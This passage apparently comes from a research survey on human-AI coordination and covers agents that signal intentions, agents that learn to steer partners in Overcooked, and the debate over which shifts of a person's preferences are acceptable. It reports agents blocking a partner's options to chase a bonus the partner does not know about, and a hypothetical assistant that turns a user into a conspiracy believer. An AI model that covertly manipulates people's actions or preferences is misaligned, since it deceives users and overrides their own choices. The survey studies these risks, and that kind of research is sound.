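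In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five types of agent. A team scored only if both players reached the same kind of goal, a star or a triangle, without colliding. One agent had practised with a simulated person who inferred its goal and responded to it. Teams with this agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent, including one that had practised with a clone of human play (p < .0001). In one layout, the agent that had practised with the simulated person moved up towards the star straight away, and 10 of its 12 partners went to the star too. A self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners matched it.

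Designing an agent for a partner who reads its intentions still relies on an assumption about how that partner behaves. In simulation, the new agent averaged 0.77 with a partner who inferred its goal, compared with 0.66 for the clone-trained agent. With a partner who ignored its intentions, the new agent did worse than the clone-trained agent, 0.58 to 0.63. Yu and colleagues also assume that how people interpret the agent stays the same, although long experience with it may change that.

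*NestRL* (2026) trains agents in stages with partners who adapt. An agent that had practised with fixed partners learned to wait until its partner revealed which recipe it was making. When both had the same abilities, the agent committed to a recipe after its partner in 85.5% of games. The next agent practised with these waiting partners and learned to take the lead. This method gives agents experience with partners who adapt, but those partners are other agents, whose habits may differ from people's.

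An assistant can also show its intentions on the screen without changing how it acts. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on an Overcooked agent's past games to predict its next three actions, and showed these predictions as arrows and icons in the game's kitchen. The network needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so it can be added to agents that have no explicit plan.

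Of the 87 participants, some saw these predictions, some saw random ones and some saw none. Accurate predictions raised scores significantly in four of the five kitchens, with both a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. Random predictions did not raise scores, so merely showing arrows did not explain the gains. In the fifth kitchen, the division of work was obvious and the players' paths rarely crossed, leaving little to coordinate.

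People who saw the trained network's predictions also felt better able to anticipate the agent. The predictions were usually less accurate with real partners than in the earlier tests with AI partners. They still matched 60% to 87% of the agent's actions, depending on the agent and kitchen. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with such a display to mislead people.

### When prediction becomes steering

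An assistant that can predict how a person will respond can choose its actions to produce a particular response. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this in the game Overcooked, using only recordings of people playing together. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human player delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate near the person, who then dropped an onion and went to serve the soup.

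Nobody in the recordings had deliberately put down a plate for their partner to pick up. But some players had put a plate down after picking it up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Reinforcement learning combined these two behaviors into a plan. In another task, tomato soup earned double, and the agent blocked the way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes. It estimated the person's current strategy from their recent moves, so it could stop blocking once they had changed strategy.

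Ten people tested the agents. In the tomato task, the agent that tracked their strategy scored higher than the other agents, and its score rose during each game. When its partner was a program that always fetched onions, it did no better than the others. This suggests that its advantage came from changing what people did.

Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", because an agent can coach people towards better strategies or push them towards the wrong objective. The score doesn't show which of these happened. A person who plays for the ordinary points has no reason to prefer tomatoes, and an agent that blocks the onions takes away a choice without explaining why.

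### When the goal changes too

An assistant can influence what a person wants as well as what they do. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran draw on psychology and economics to argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with technology. An assistance game with a fixed reward function does not model this process.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models people whose reward functions can change during the task. Under the paper's definition, an assistant influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing. This covers a good tutor as well as a manipulative one, so a separate rule is needed to determine which influence is acceptable.

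In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but the first exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 if doing nothing scores 0. An assistant that maximizes the total of his scores at each moment will therefore convert him, although he didn't want this at the start.

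Using Bob's original judgement would protect him, but the same approach can cause problems in other cases. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant always follows her first request, she can never legitimately change her mind. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and then keeps him in that life even though he hates it.

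Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules an assistant could follow:

| What guides the assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Making them easier to please can pay off |
| Their judgement at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their judgement at the start | It can lock in old wishes, or change the person in pursuing them |
| The judgements they would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping them improve those judgements, and can still cause harmful influence |
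| Their judgement at each moment, with no influence on their wishes allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Their judgement of the next step only | Clickbait can still pay off, and the assistant can't plan ahead |
| One judgement that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Improvement by the standards of every version of the person | There may be no such improvement |

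The last rule allows a policy only if, for every reward function the person could come to have,

expected total reward with the assistant ≥ expected total reward if it does nothing

It then chooses among the policies that pass, excluding any policy if another is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one. This permits influence that every version would welcome. But the Bob who rejects conspiracy theories and the Bob who believes them disagree completely, so the assistant is only allowed to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows all the possible reward functions and how they change, which real assistants would also have to learn.

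Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how far and how fast an assistant may shift someone's preferences away from a baseline. This would allow some influence without requiring every possible version of the person to agree. But someone has to choose the baseline and the limit, and measuring a person's preferences can change those preferences. For example, Kanwal and Tran note that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate.

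Another approach is to make influence visible. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and proposes an interface that exposes manipulative tactics. By this definition, Yu and colleagues' readable agent is not manipulative when it heads for the star to show its goal, but an agent that blocks the onions for a bonus its partner doesn't know about may well be.

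Some people object to AI influence even when it is open. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Awareness of the influence may not protect those decisions. In the *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) experiment, people clearly noticed when an AI adapted its advice to their context, but their rankings of the options still moved towards the AI's. A warning that names the assistant's objective might work better, because people can notice personalization without knowing what the assistant is trying to achieve.
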